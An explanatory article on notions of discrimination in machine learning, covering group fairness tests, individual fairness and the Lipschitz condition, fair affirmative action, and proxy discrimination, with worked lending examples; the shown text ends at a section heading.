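# Individual fairness, proxy discrimination, delayed outcomes and affirmative action as notions of discrimination in machine learning

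## Tests that compare groups, and four questions they leave open

Fairness in machine learning is the study of whether, and in what sense, decision rules learned from data discriminate against people. Lenders, employers, universities and courts use such rules to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a university place or bail. Most tests for discrimination compare groups, such as the share of women a rule selects with the share of men, or its mistakes about black defendants with its mistakes about white defendants. Between 2011 and 2018, computer scientists proposed four other ways to define discrimination, each starting from something that group comparisons leave out.

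A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will default. A machine-learning system builds one by finding patterns in past cases with known outcomes. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes the usual inputs for loan decisions, which include credit history, the amount requested, employment, income, address, age, gender and marital status. Some of these are protected attributes, characteristics on which discrimination is unlawful or at least suspect. Race and sex are the standard examples of protected attributes.

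Many classifiers first produce a score, often an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. Somebody then picks a threshold, and the bank lends to applicants who score above it and refuses those below. A higher threshold means fewer defaults but also more refusals of people who would have repaid, so the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision.

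### One bank, four tests

An imaginary bank has 200 applicants, half "green" and half "blue". It gives each applicant either a high score, meaning an 80% chance of repayment, or a low score, meaning a 20% chance. It lends to everyone with a high score and no one else, regardless of colour.

| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| High score (gets a loan) | 50, of whom 40 repay | 20, of whom 16 repay |
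| Low score (refused) | 50, of whom 10 would repay | 80, of whom 16 would repay |
| Would repay, in total | 50 | 32 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| Share of would-be repayers who get a loan | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Share of would-be defaulters who get a loan | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Share of borrowers who repay | 80% | 80% |

A real bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The table supposes that somebody knows.

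Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal selection rates. The bank fails this test because its rates are 50% and 20%. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the criterion well suited to employment or admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object more generally that the criterion rules out the perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their base rates, the share of each group that would succeed. If the bank had perfect foresight and lent to exactly those who would repay, it would make 50 green loans and 32 blue ones, and it would still fail.

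US employment regulation contains a looser standard of the same kind. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If the bank were an employer, its ratio of 40% would be well below that threshold, but 40 blue selections instead of 20 would be enough to pass. In machine learning, *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes relaxed versions of statistical parity whose tolerance often matches the four-fifths rule.

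Hardt and colleagues propose a different comparison, which they call equality of opportunity. It requires equal true positive rates: among the people in each group who would repay, the same share should get a loan. Here the bank scores 80% for green applicants and 50% for blue ones, so it fails again. Perfect foresight would pass, and in general the criterion becomes easier to meet as predictions improve, which gives the lender a reason to collect better data about the group it predicts badly. (A stricter version, equalised odds, also requires equal false positive rates, the shares of would-be defaulters who get loans.)

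Meeting the criterion may require a separate threshold for each group. Because this bank's score is so coarse, it requires a lottery among low scorers, which Hardt and colleagues allow through randomised thresholds. If the bank kept its green loans unchanged, it would have to lend to 48 of the 80 low-scoring blue applicants to reach an 80% true positive rate. It would then make 68 blue loans in total, compared with the 50 needed for statistical parity. With a better score, statistical parity would require more blue loans than this criterion, so neither is always less demanding than the other.

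The last test compares what a score means in each group. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, about 80% of the people who receive a score of 80% succeed, and likewise for every other score. The bank passes this test. Calibration matters because without it a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat two people with the same score differently according to their group, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

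### Why the tests conflict

So one set of loans passes one test and fails the others, and the invented numbers are not to blame. Kleinberg and colleagues considered calibration together with two further conditions: that people who will succeed get the same average score in both groups, and that people who will fail do too. They proved that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Coming close does not help much, since a score that nearly meets all three conditions must nearly be in one of those two situations. (In the table, future repayers have an average score of 68% if green and 50% if blue.) Chouldechova reached a companion result for yes-or-no decisions from a short identity:

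false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × true positive rate

where p is the group's base rate and v is the share of those selected who succeed. For the green group this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%; for the blue group it gives about 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 6%. If v is the same for both groups, p differs, and at least some borrowers default, then the true positive rates and the false positive rates cannot both match. A lender could still equalise one of the two.

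Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Defenders of the tool replied that a given score meant much the same risk of reoffending for either race. Both findings hold in the Broward County data, where 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With base rates that far apart, a tool whose scores mean much the same risk for either race was bound to show some imbalance of the kind ProPublica reported.

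### Deleting the protected attribute

Hardt and colleagues reject "fairness through unawareness", the idea of keeping race and sex out of the data and letting the classifier work from the rest. They reject it because of redundant encodings, which are other features that can predict the missing attribute, alone or in combination. Address is the classic example. Redlining denies financial services to whole neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or people of colour, and a company can do this without recording anyone's race.

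Online data make the difficulty worse. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) cites an informal study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men. Deleting his own stated preference from his profile would have hidden very little. Such an encoding can also exist without anyone knowing about it. Makhlouf and colleagues recount how St George's Hospital Medical School built an automated screening system from records of earlier manual decisions. The human screeners had rejected applications with mistakes in English, which non-native speakers made more often, and the system came to associate race, birthplace and address with rejection. The association remained after non-native applicants' English improved.

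Ignoring the attribute can also cause mistakes. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering, while the most talented students in the majority go into finance. A recruiter who screens everyone for economics, because that finds the best people in the majority, will pick the wrong members of the minority. The recruiter would choose better knowing which group each candidate belonged to.

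US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, which differ partly in whether the decision uses the protected attribute at all. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines disparate treatment as the intentional and direct use of a protected attribute for a prohibited purpose. For example, a lender might refuse applicants because of their race.

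A practice has disparate impact when it leads to significantly different outcomes for a protected group, even if it never mentions the group. An example is an employer requiring a high-school diploma that has little to do with the job. Showing discrimination also requires tracing the difference to a feature correlated with the protected attribute, and business necessity may excuse the use of that feature.

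Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) write in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* that disparate treatment emphasizes procedure, while disparate impact emphasizes outcomes. Regulators are changing how they apply the two concepts. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has proposed to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

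### What the records leave out

To run the group tests, an auditor needs only each person's group, the score or decision they received, and, for every test except statistical parity and the four-fifths rule, what they went on to do. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious" and defend them on practical grounds. The formula behind a score is often secret. Even when it is public, looking beyond this data means interpreting particular features or making causal assumptions about them, and people will disagree about those. Oblivious tests avoid both problems, but they give the same result for any two situations that produce the same data, however different the situations are.

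Statistical parity does not constrain who within a group gets the loans. The bank could satisfy it by lending to the 50 high-scoring green applicants and 50 low-scoring blue ones, while refusing all 20 high-scoring blue applicants. About 40 of the 50 blue borrowers would then default, and the bank could use that record to justify refusing blue applicants in future. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A careless bank that picked blue applicants at random would produce a weaker version of it without malice. Requiring equal true positive rates would expose this abuse, but not a bank that met the required rate by lending to blue men but no blue women. As Carey and Wu note, group statistics protect the "average" member of a group and guarantee nothing to individuals or subgroups. Dwork and colleagues propose testing whether similar people are treated similarly. Under their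 test, two people's chances of each decision may differ no more than the people themselves differ in ways relevant to the task.

Hardt and colleagues prove that data on group, score and outcome can fail to reveal how a rule reached its decisions. They construct two lending scenarios. In one, the most accurate score combines an applicant's financial activity with a stand-in for group membership, such as the languages spoken at home, which most people would call profiling. In the other, the most accurate score is the applicant's wealth, which differs between the groups and directly determines the chance of repayment. They choose the numbers so that group, score and outcome have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. A test that uses only those three quantities must therefore give both scores the same result. Datta and colleagues instead look inside the model for an intermediate computation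 that is associated with a protected attribute and also influences the output.

The file also covers only one round of decisions. Suppose the bank reaches statistical parity in a less perverse way, by keeping its 20 good blue borrowers and adding 30 with low scores. About 24 of the newcomers will default. A default costs the bank money and damages the borrower's credit score, so a policy that looks equal on the day of the decision may leave blue applicants worse off when they next apply. Whether it does depends on how much a default lowers a score and how much a repaid loan raises it, and none of the tests includes either figure. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, measure whether a decision rule later raises or lowers a group's average score.

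Finally, other people base their own decisions on the first one. A university that admits everyone above the same exam mark ignores group membership in admissions, but an employer who later reads its graduates' transcripts may still have reason to demand better grades from one group than from the other. In *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action*, Kannan, Roth and Ziani (2018) ask what a university could do through its admissions and grading to give equally able students from both groups the same chance of getting the job.

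## Individual fairness: similar people should be treated similarly

In 2010 the *Wall Street Journal* described how a tracking network called x+1 sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, using their browsing history, location and shopping. One segment, "White Picket Fences", covered people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income of just over $50,000. Capital One used the segments to decide which credit cards to show a visitor. This raised concerns about steering, the illegal practice of guiding minorities towards worse credit offers. Dwork and colleagues use this case as their main example, and design a procedure that would make such a system fair without requiring anyone to trust the credit card company.

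The procedure separates two parties. The data owner, here the tracking network, holds the personal data and is trusted to be honest. The vendor, here Capital One, wants to classify people and may be careless or malicious. The vendor states how much it would lose from each possible decision about each person, and the data owner works out the decisions subject to a fairness condition that the vendor cannot alter. The vendor can still profit from its market research, and it has less to fear from regulators because the condition holds whatever losses it states.

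The condition depends on a similarity metric, a function d(x, y) that gives the distance between any two people for a particular task. The same two people can be close for one task and far apart for another. Cynthia Dwork points out in Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016) that advertisers may sensibly distinguish between people when selling hair products in ways that would be illegal when selling financial products. The metric is public and open to argument, and a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. Ideally it would reflect who is truly alike, though in practice it would be society's best approximation. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available is among the most challenging parts of their framework.

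People who agree on a metric can still make different decisions. Two advertisers could accept the same measure of creditworthiness while one looks for customers with good credit and the other for customers with bad credit.

*Fairness in Machine Learning* (Procaccia and de Raaij, 2026) describes envy-freeness, which defines fairness between individuals without a metric. It requires that nobody prefers someone else's chances to their own. This suits advertising, where people want different things. It is little use for loans, because everyone prefers approval, so the lender would have to give every applicant the same chance of it.

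### The Lipschitz condition

A classifier M, in this framework, assigns each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible decisions. For a loan, M(x) is simply x's chance of approval. The classifier is individually fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures the distance between two probability distributions. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition: the output may not change faster than the input.

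The framework gives each person a probability of approval because a definite yes or no can treat nearly identical people in opposite ways. If a lender approves everyone with a credit score of 620 or more, an applicant at 619 is certain to be refused and an applicant at 620 is certain to be approved, even though they are almost the same for the lender's purposes.

*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) shows that when applicants can improve their scores, the jump in outcomes at a threshold moves but does not disappear. In the paper's model, applicants close enough to the threshold raise their scores to reach it, while those slightly further away don't try because the effort would outweigh the benefit of approval. The jump in outcomes now falls between these two groups. Effort jumps there too, since one applicant puts in nearly as much as approval is worth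 and an almost identical one puts in none. Zuo and Khalili prove that a fixed threshold violates individual fairness whenever differences between applicants reliably show up in their scores. A threshold drawn at random satisfies it, provided that its distribution is spread out enough.

Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for D. Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences in probability:

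D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

For a yes-or-no decision, this is the difference between the two chances of approval, so chances of 40% and 30% are 0.1 apart. It can never exceed 1, so two people whom the metric places at a distance of 1 or more may receive completely different treatment. Whoever sets the metric has to scale it with that in mind.

The other choice looks at ratios:

D_∞(P, Q) = the largest value of |log(P(a)/Q(a))| over all decisions a

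Under D_∞, chances of 1% and 0.1% are about 2.3 apart, while under total variation they are only 0.009 apart. D_∞ has no upper limit, so the metric can use distances well below 1 for similar people and well above 1 for dissimilar ones. However, an outcome that is certain for one person must also be certain for everyone at a finite distance from them, so if one person has no chance of approval, neither do the others.

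D_∞ comes from differential privacy, Dwork's earlier work on publishing statistics from a database without revealing much about any one person in it. If x and y are two databases instead of two people, and the distance between them is a constant times the number of records in which they differ, the Lipschitz condition becomes the definition of differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues use this connection to borrow a privacy technique that produces fair rules faster than the general method, with a bounded loss when the metric has a simple enough geometry.

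### The vendor's best fair rule

Giving everyone the same chances always satisfies the condition, and is usually useless. The data owner therefore looks for the fair rule that costs the vendor least:

minimise the average over people x of Σ M(x)(a) × L(x, a)

subject to D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y

where M(x)(a) is the chance that x receives decision a, and L(x, a) is the vendor's loss if that happens. This is a linear program, a problem in which the objective and the constraints are all linear, and computers solve such problems efficiently. The absolute values in D_tv look like an obstacle. Procaccia and de Raaij remove them by adding a variable for each one and requiring it to be at least as large as the difference taken in either direction.

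Suppose a lender has three applicants, a, b and c, who lie at 0, 0.1 and 0.4 on a line. Approving them is worth +1, −0.2 and −1 to the lender. Without a fairness condition, the lender approves only a and earns 1. Under the condition, with total variation as the distance between outcome distributions, the approval probabilities of a and b may differ by at most 0.1, those of b and c by 0.3, and those of a and c by 0.4.

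Raising all three chances together loses money, because the three values add up to −0.2, so the lender sets c's chance to zero. That limits a's chance to 0.4. Raising a's and b's chances together is profitable, because it gains 1 on a for every 0.2 it loses on b, so the lender raises a's chance to 0.4, where b's must be at least 0.3. The most profitable fair chances are therefore 0.4, 0.3 and 0, which earn 0.4 − 0.06 = 0.34.

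This result depends on how much approving c costs the lender. If it cost only 0.5, raising all three chances together would be profitable, and the best chances would be 1, 0.9 and 0.6. Applicant a would go from a 40% chance of approval to certain approval, although neither a nor the metric had changed.

Applicant a may also object to the lottery itself, because the lender refuses the loan 60% of the time even though it would gain from making it. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, argue that adding noise to achieve individual fairness is arguably unfair because it blurs real differences in qualification. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, object that the same person may get a different answer on each attempt, so someone who keeps trying will eventually get the answer they want.

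The lender can partly remedy the second complaint by drawing one random number between 0 and 1 and approving everyone whose chance is at least that high. A returning applicant then gets the same answer, and similar applicants get the same decision more often. If the lender drew separately for a and b, they would receive different decisions 46% of the time (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3). With a shared draw, this happens only 10% of the time, which is exactly the difference in their chances. Wu and colleagues prove that a shared threshold preserves individual fairness perfectly, but it makes the total number of approvals vary more. For example, a thousand applicants with a 40% chance would all be approved or all be rejected. Wu and colleagues also devise a compromise that uses a hashing technique that tends to group similar people. This keeps the total steadier but gives up a little fairness.

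More fundamentally, the linear program covers only the people in the data. Rothblum and Yona (2018) show in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* that a rule can be perfectly fair to everyone in a training sample but unfair to the population the sample came from. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they construct a learning task for which a simple, fully accurate and fully fair rule exists, but no efficient algorithm that requires perfect fairness can find a rule much better than guessing.

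Rothblum and Yona solve this by allowing some exceptions. For two people drawn at random, the difference in their chances may exceed the distance between them by more than a small margin γ only with a small probability α. Fairness in this looser sense carries over from a large enough sample to the population, and efficient algorithms can achieve it for some common kinds of model. But Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that a group making up less than a fraction α of the population could fall entirely within the exceptions, as could any single person. This weakens the protection of individuals that made the original definition appealing.

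### Three cases against statistical parity

Dwork and colleagues give three cases in which a rule has equal selection rates and still treats people unfairly.

The recruiter who screens everyone for economics can satisfy parity and still pick the wrong members of the minority, which "Fairness Through Awareness" calls reduced utility. A metric based on knowledge of both cultures would put the minority's engineers close to the majority's financiers, and the recruiter would have to give them similar chances. In her interview with Quanta Magazine, Dwork explains that this cross-cultural knowledge is the "awareness" in the title.

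Individual fairness is therefore different from ignoring group membership, although people sometimes equate the two. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, liken individual fairness to the traditional colour-blind argument that it is unjust for one group to face a higher threshold than another. In the original framework, however, applying a single standard to every group can be unfair, as in the recruiter example.

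In the self-fulfilling prophecy, a bank lends to weak blue applicants in order to build a record against blue applicants in general. A milder version apparently occurs in hiring, where auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates but not that it invites the strongest ones. Dwork and colleagues hold that the Lipschitz condition prevents this, and it does, though somewhat indirectly. The condition limits how much two people's chances can differ but doesn't determine who should have the better chance, so a lender could still favour weak blue applicants over strong ones. However, it would have to favour equally weak green applicants almost as much, and turn away strong green ones. The blue record would then look no worse than the green record for similar people, and the lender would lose money on both. The same reasoning applies to "reverse tokenism", in which a bank refuses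 one excellent majority applicant so that it can point to the refusal when a minority applicant complains. The bank would have to refuse other excellent applicants too.

Subset targeting is unfair because of which members of each group the advertiser selects. An advertiser could show a product at equal rates to both groups, but choose members of the minority who are likely to want it and members of the majority who almost certainly do not. Nearly everyone who clicks will then belong to the minority. Parity for a group also does not protect its subgroups. If parity applies to people who are HIV-positive, an advertiser can still target those who have AIDS and compensate by showing the advertisement to fewer of the others. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether the Lipschitz condition would hide such information better.

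Xu and Strohmer think the first two cases count only against parity on its own. If the decision-maker must also be as accurate as parity permits, it cannot pick minority members carelessly, and if full parity would reduce accuracy too much, it can narrow the gap instead of closing it. This is a good answer to the case of the careless recruiter, but it is less convincing for the malicious lender, because someone has to make the lender pursue accuracy, and Dwork and colleagues set out to avoid relying on that kind of trust. Xu and Strohmer do not claim to solve subset targeting.

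### How unequal can a fair rule be?

Individual fairness can produce unequal selection rates between groups. Dwork and colleagues use the earthmover distance to work out the largest possible gap. If each group is represented by a pile of earth spread over its members' positions in the metric, and the two piles weigh the same, the earthmover distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. Work here means the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels.

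Both parts of the theorem use total variation distance. If d is a true metric, which requires among other things that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, then the gap in selection rates under any individually fair rule is at most the earthmover distance between the groups. If in addition no two people are more than 1 apart, some individually fair rule produces a gap equal to the earthmover distance.

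The gap in approval rates cannot exceed the earthmover distance between the groups. If each member of one group is paired with a member of the other, the chances of approval within each pair differ by no more than the distance between the two people, so the groups' average chances differ by no more than the average distance across pairs. The pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit. The proof that a fair rule can reach this limit uses linear programming duality, because finding the largest gap and finding the smallest average distance are two forms of the same problem. The extra condition matters because a gap in rates can never exceed 1, while the distance between two groups could be 5. For D_∞ the earthmover distance is still an upper limit, but Dwork and colleagues leave the exact size of the largest gap as an open question.

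In the example of the three applicants, suppose that green applicants are half a's and half b's, that blue applicants are half b's and half c's, and that the groups are equally large. The b's are now twice as common as the a's or the c's, but the lender's best fair chances are still 0.4 for a, 0.3 for b and 0 for c. The selection rate is 0.35 for green applicants and 0.15 for blue ones, a gap of 0.20. Turning the green pile into the blue one means leaving the b's in place and moving the other half from a to c, a distance of 0.4, so the work is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. This equals the gap, so the lender has produced the largest gap the condition allows by maximising profit, with no interest in anyone's colour.

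The blue rate is 43% of the green rate, so an individually fair rule fails the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 80%. The theorem can never guarantee a pass, because it limits the difference between two rates, while the four-fifths rule concerns their ratio. Even if the groups were only 0.01 apart, a fair lender could approve 2% of one group and 1% of the other.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) treats individual fairness and statistical parity as requirements that a rule's output stay stable when something changes. For individual fairness, the change is a small movement of one person in the metric. For statistical parity, it is a change in the mix of groups in the population. If a share π of the lender's applicants are blue, the lender approves a fraction 0.35 − 0.20π of all applicants, and the slope of that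 line is the gap between the groups' approval rates. The lender's rule satisfies individual fairness but violates statistical parity, because its overall approval rate changes with the mix.

### Fair affirmative action

A hostile vendor can exploit this kind of gap. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population that is one-tenth minority, in which everyone falls into two tight, distant clusters under a metric based on something like credit scores. In a population of 1,000, the low cluster holds 90 members of the minority and 90 of the majority, and the high cluster holds the other 10 and 810. An individually fair vendor may offer good loan terms to the high cluster and worse terms to the low one, which seems reasonable. But it may also show the low cluster an advertisement designed to drive people away. The vendor would then lose 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority without treating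 similar people differently.

Adding statistical parity as a further constraint prevents this, but it severely limits the decision maker. If people in the high cluster see the good offer with probability p and those in the low cluster with probability q, the minority's rate is 0.1p + 0.9q and the majority's is 0.9p + 0.1q. These are equal only when p = q, so everyone gets the same treatment and the vendor's preferences have no effect. The lender faces the same problem. Parity between green and blue forces a and c to have equal chances, so the gain on one cancels the loss on the other, and the lender can do no better than refuse everybody.

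Xu and Strohmer prove a broader result about this conflict. They consider adjusting predictions after training to achieve parity, without randomisation, and measure accuracy by squared error. Unless the original predictions already satisfy parity, the most accurate adjustment breaks the Lipschitz condition, no matter what fixed multiple of the distance between two people is allowed as the difference between their predictions. The same holds for partial parity, because the best adjustment moves the two groups' predictions in different directions, so two people in different groups with the same original prediction end up with different ones. A looser condition, which requires only that people within some distance ε of each other get predictions within δ of each other, allows partial parity and sometimes full parity.

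Dwork and colleagues respond by requiring parity and relaxing the Lipschitz condition between the groups, while keeping it within each group. They call the resulting two-step procedure "fair affirmative action".

1. Assign each member of the minority S a lottery over members of the majority T. Taken together, the lotteries must cover T evenly, to within a small tolerance, and similar members of S must get similar lotteries. Among all the assignments that meet these requirements, choose the one with the smallest average distance between people and their counterparts.
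2. Solve the original linear program for T alone, after adding to the vendor's loss on each member of T its losses on the members of S who may draw that person. Each member of S then draws a counterpart and receives that person's treatment.

For the lender, S is the blue group and T is the green group. Several assignments tie, each with an average distance of 0.20. One of them gives a blue b a 65% chance of drawing a green a and a 35% chance of drawing a green b, and gives a blue c the reverse. The table compares the outcomes for four applicants, one of each kind.

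| Rule | Green a | Green b | Blue b | Blue c | Selection rates (green, blue) | Lender's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50%, 0% | 1.00 |
| Individual fairness | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 35%, 15% | 0.28 |
| Individual fairness and parity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0%, 0% | 0 |
| Fair affirmative action | 10% | 0% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 5%, 5% | 0.05 |
| The same, ignoring losses on blue applicants | 100% | 90% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 95%, 95% | −0.31 |

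Fair affirmative action achieves parity and still gives similar people of the same colour similar chances. It does not guarantee this for similar people of different colours. In the middle columns, the two b's are identical according to the metric, but the blue one has a 6.5% chance and the green one has none. Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on such violations. For each member of S, the worst violation is the largest amount by which their difference in treatment from any member of T exceeds their distance from that member. Averaged over S, this is at most the average distance travelled in the first step.

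In this small case, parity comes from levelling down, with the selection rate for blue applicants falling from 15% under individual fairness alone to 5%. The last row shows an option that Dwork and colleagues mention, in which the vendor has no say about members of S, perhaps because it knows little about them or has discriminated against them in the past. The selection rates then rise to 95% and the lender loses money. The construction therefore ensures that the groups have equal selection rates, but how high those rates are depends heavily on whose losses are counted.

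Dwork and colleagues prefer this to the simpler method of imposing parity and dropping every constraint between the groups, because keeping people close to their counterparts discourages a vendor from picking the wrong members of S. The protection is incomplete, since in the lender's case an assignment that favoured blue c's over blue b's would have had the same average distance.

They also suggest changing the metric instead of the constraint. One argument for affirmative action is that current measures miss potential that people had no chance to develop. On that view, the metric should treat the strongest members of S as similar to the strongest members of T, whatever their scores. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Dwork compares this approach to the Texas policy of guaranteeing the top students from each high school a place at any state university. She also cites the economist John Roemer,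 who proposed grouping students by their mothers' education and selecting those in each group who spend the most hours on homework. A student from a family with little education may never have seen anyone study for long hours, so Roemer compares that student only with others whose mothers have similar education.

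## Proxy discrimination: when a model relies on a stand-in for a protected attribute

Individual fairness compares the chances that a rule gives to different people, and pays no attention to how the rule arrives at them. Datta and colleagues look at the working, partly because a disparate-impact case depends on which feature caused the difference in outcomes, and a remedy has to change that feature. They therefore search inside a model for a proxy, an intermediate step that tracks a protected attribute and affects the result. (Statisticians and some US legal writers use "proxy" more narrowly, for something that stands in for a quantity that is hard to observe, such as a diploma for competence.)

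In the same year, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) applied the same definition to privacy in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*. Their main example is the US retailer Target, which drew criticism in 2012 for using customers' purchases to predict which of them were pregnant and marketing baby products to them. They accept that a company with detailed records can always infer such things, and ask only that its systems not act on the inference. By the same standard, a bank that could work out its applicants' race from their postcodes does nothing wrong unless its model uses that information.

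### Four banks

Datta and colleagues imagine four banks that decide on home loans in different ways. To put numbers on their examples, suppose that half the applicants are white and half are black, and that equal numbers live in each of four postcodes, two entirely white and two entirely black. Half of each racial group has a high interest in taking out a loan, so interest is independent of race.

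| Bank | Who gets an offer | Selection rate (white, black) | Step to examine | Association with race | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | White applicants | 100%, 0% | Race | 1 | 0.5 |
| Inferred use | Both white postcodes | 100%, 0% | Is the postcode white? | 1 | 0.5 |
| No use | One white and one black postcode, both suburban | 50%, 50% | Is the postcode suburban? | 0 | 0.5 |
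| Masked use | Interested applicants from white postcodes, uninterested ones from black postcodes | 50%, 50% | Is the postcode white? | 1 | 0.5 |

The masked bank selects black and white applicants at equal rates, but it makes offers to black applicants only if they are unlikely to accept. In the paper's text, the bank lends to all white applicants and to anyone else with little interest, which would give selection rates of 100% for white applicants and 50% for black applicants. In the paper's diagram, the bank also refuses uninterested white applicants, which makes the rates equal.

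An auditor with black-box access can submit applications to a model and see its decisions, but cannot read the model itself. The auditor can detect explicit use of race by changing only an applicant's race, and inferred use by comparing selection rates. The other two banks both have selection rates of 50% and use a postcode that reveals race. If the auditor gives each applicant the postcode of another applicant chosen at random, the decision changes half the time at either bank, so this test cannot tell them apart.

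The auditor could still expose the masked bank by looking only at interested applicants, because the bank approves all the white ones and none of the black ones. Datta and colleagues say only that telling the two banks apart from outside is "non-trivial". It is easy with two features, but a real model may have dozens, and the auditor would have to guess which combination of them hides the gap. With white-box access, the auditor can read the model and find the step that sorts postcodes by race.

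### Association and influence

The definition treats a model as a program p and splits it in two. One part, p₁, is the intermediate step under suspicion. The other, p₂, is the rest of the program, with a variable u where that step used to be. Putting p₁ back in place of u must give the original program. Datta and colleagues call this a decomposition. For the masked bank, one decomposition is

p₁: is the postcode white?

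p₂: if u is yes, approve when interest is high; otherwise approve when interest is low

Association measures how closely the result of p₁, written X, tracks the protected attribute Z. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. If H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X for someone who knows Z, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together, then

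d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

This quantity, normalised mutual information, is 0 when X and Z are independent and 1 when each determines the other. It doesn't depend on what the values are called, so a step that outputs "yes" for every black applicant and "no" for every white one is as strong a proxy as one that does the reverse. A fairly good proxy can have a low association. With two equal groups, a yes-or-no step that identifies people's group correctly 90% of the time has an association of about 0.36, and one that is right 75% of the time has an association of only about 0.10.

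The formula measures prediction in both directions because a one-way test would flag most machine-learned models. With enough features, all the inputs together can predict almost any protected attribute. In the example, a full postcode determines race, but knowing someone's race still leaves two possible postcodes, which lowers the association to 0.5. With 1,000 equally common postcodes, each entirely white or entirely black, the association would be about 0.10.

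This protects the bank that does not use race only if the threshold is high enough. Its model contains the full postcode as well as the test for suburbs, and with four postcodes, the full postcode's association and influence are both 0.5. An auditor with a threshold of 0.4 would flag this bank too.

Influence measures how often the step changes the decision. Take two people at random, x and x′, and run the program for x using the result of p₁ for x′:

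ι(p₁, p₂) = Pr[p₂(x, p₁(x)) ≠ p₂(x, p₁(x′))]

At the masked bank, x′ comes from the other group half the time, and the decision then always flips, so the influence is 0.5. That is the highest influence possible for a yes-or-no step that splits people evenly, because a random swap leaves the step's result unchanged half the time.

A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use of a protected attribute if some decomposition has an association of at least ε and an influence above δ. The strictest version, (1, 0)-proxy use, requires a perfect proxy with nonzero influence. The printed definition measures the association of the whole program instead of p₁, so it would find no proxy use by the masked bank. This must be a mistake, because the detection algorithm and the paper's earlier, non-numerical definition both use p₁.

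### A person decides which uses are acceptable

Proxy use is not always discrimination. Datta and colleagues note that in the US, a voluntary characteristic such as a hairstyle does not count as a proxy even when it is highly correlated with race, and business necessity can excuse the use of some involuntary characteristics. They leave such decisions to a "normative judgement oracle", in practice a person or a committee, such as a compliance team with lawyers, ethicists and engineers. The oracle accepts or rejects each proxy use that the algorithm finds, and a model exhibits proxy discrimination if the oracle rejects at least one.

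In the privacy paper, Datta and colleagues play this role themselves. They trained a model on about 700 records of Portuguese school students to predict who was likely to fail a class, and found that short study time was a proxy for drinking alcohol. They considered this acceptable because study time is clearly relevant to grades, but they would have been more concerned if the proxy had been the father's education. Another model, trained on a 1987 Indonesian survey to target contraceptive advertisements, used low education as a proxy for religion, and they thought this was potentially worrying. In models for targeting credit card advertisements, they accepted a proxy for health based on income but had doubts about one based on the number of children in a family.

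Individual fairness also leaves the ethical judgement to people, but it requires much more of it in advance, because somebody has to supply the similarity metric. Datta and colleagues say that a suitable metric could in principle rule out proxy use. The oracle's task is easier, since it only judges the steps that the algorithm flags. But it doesn't get to judge the steps that the algorithm misses, and the theory offers no principle for deciding the flagged ones.

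Choosing the thresholds ε and δ also requires judgement. The privacy paper compares them to the parameters of differential privacy, which trade protection against usefulness. It suggests that an auditor with limited time could start with the proxies that have the highest association and influence.

### Why the definition has to look at the program's text

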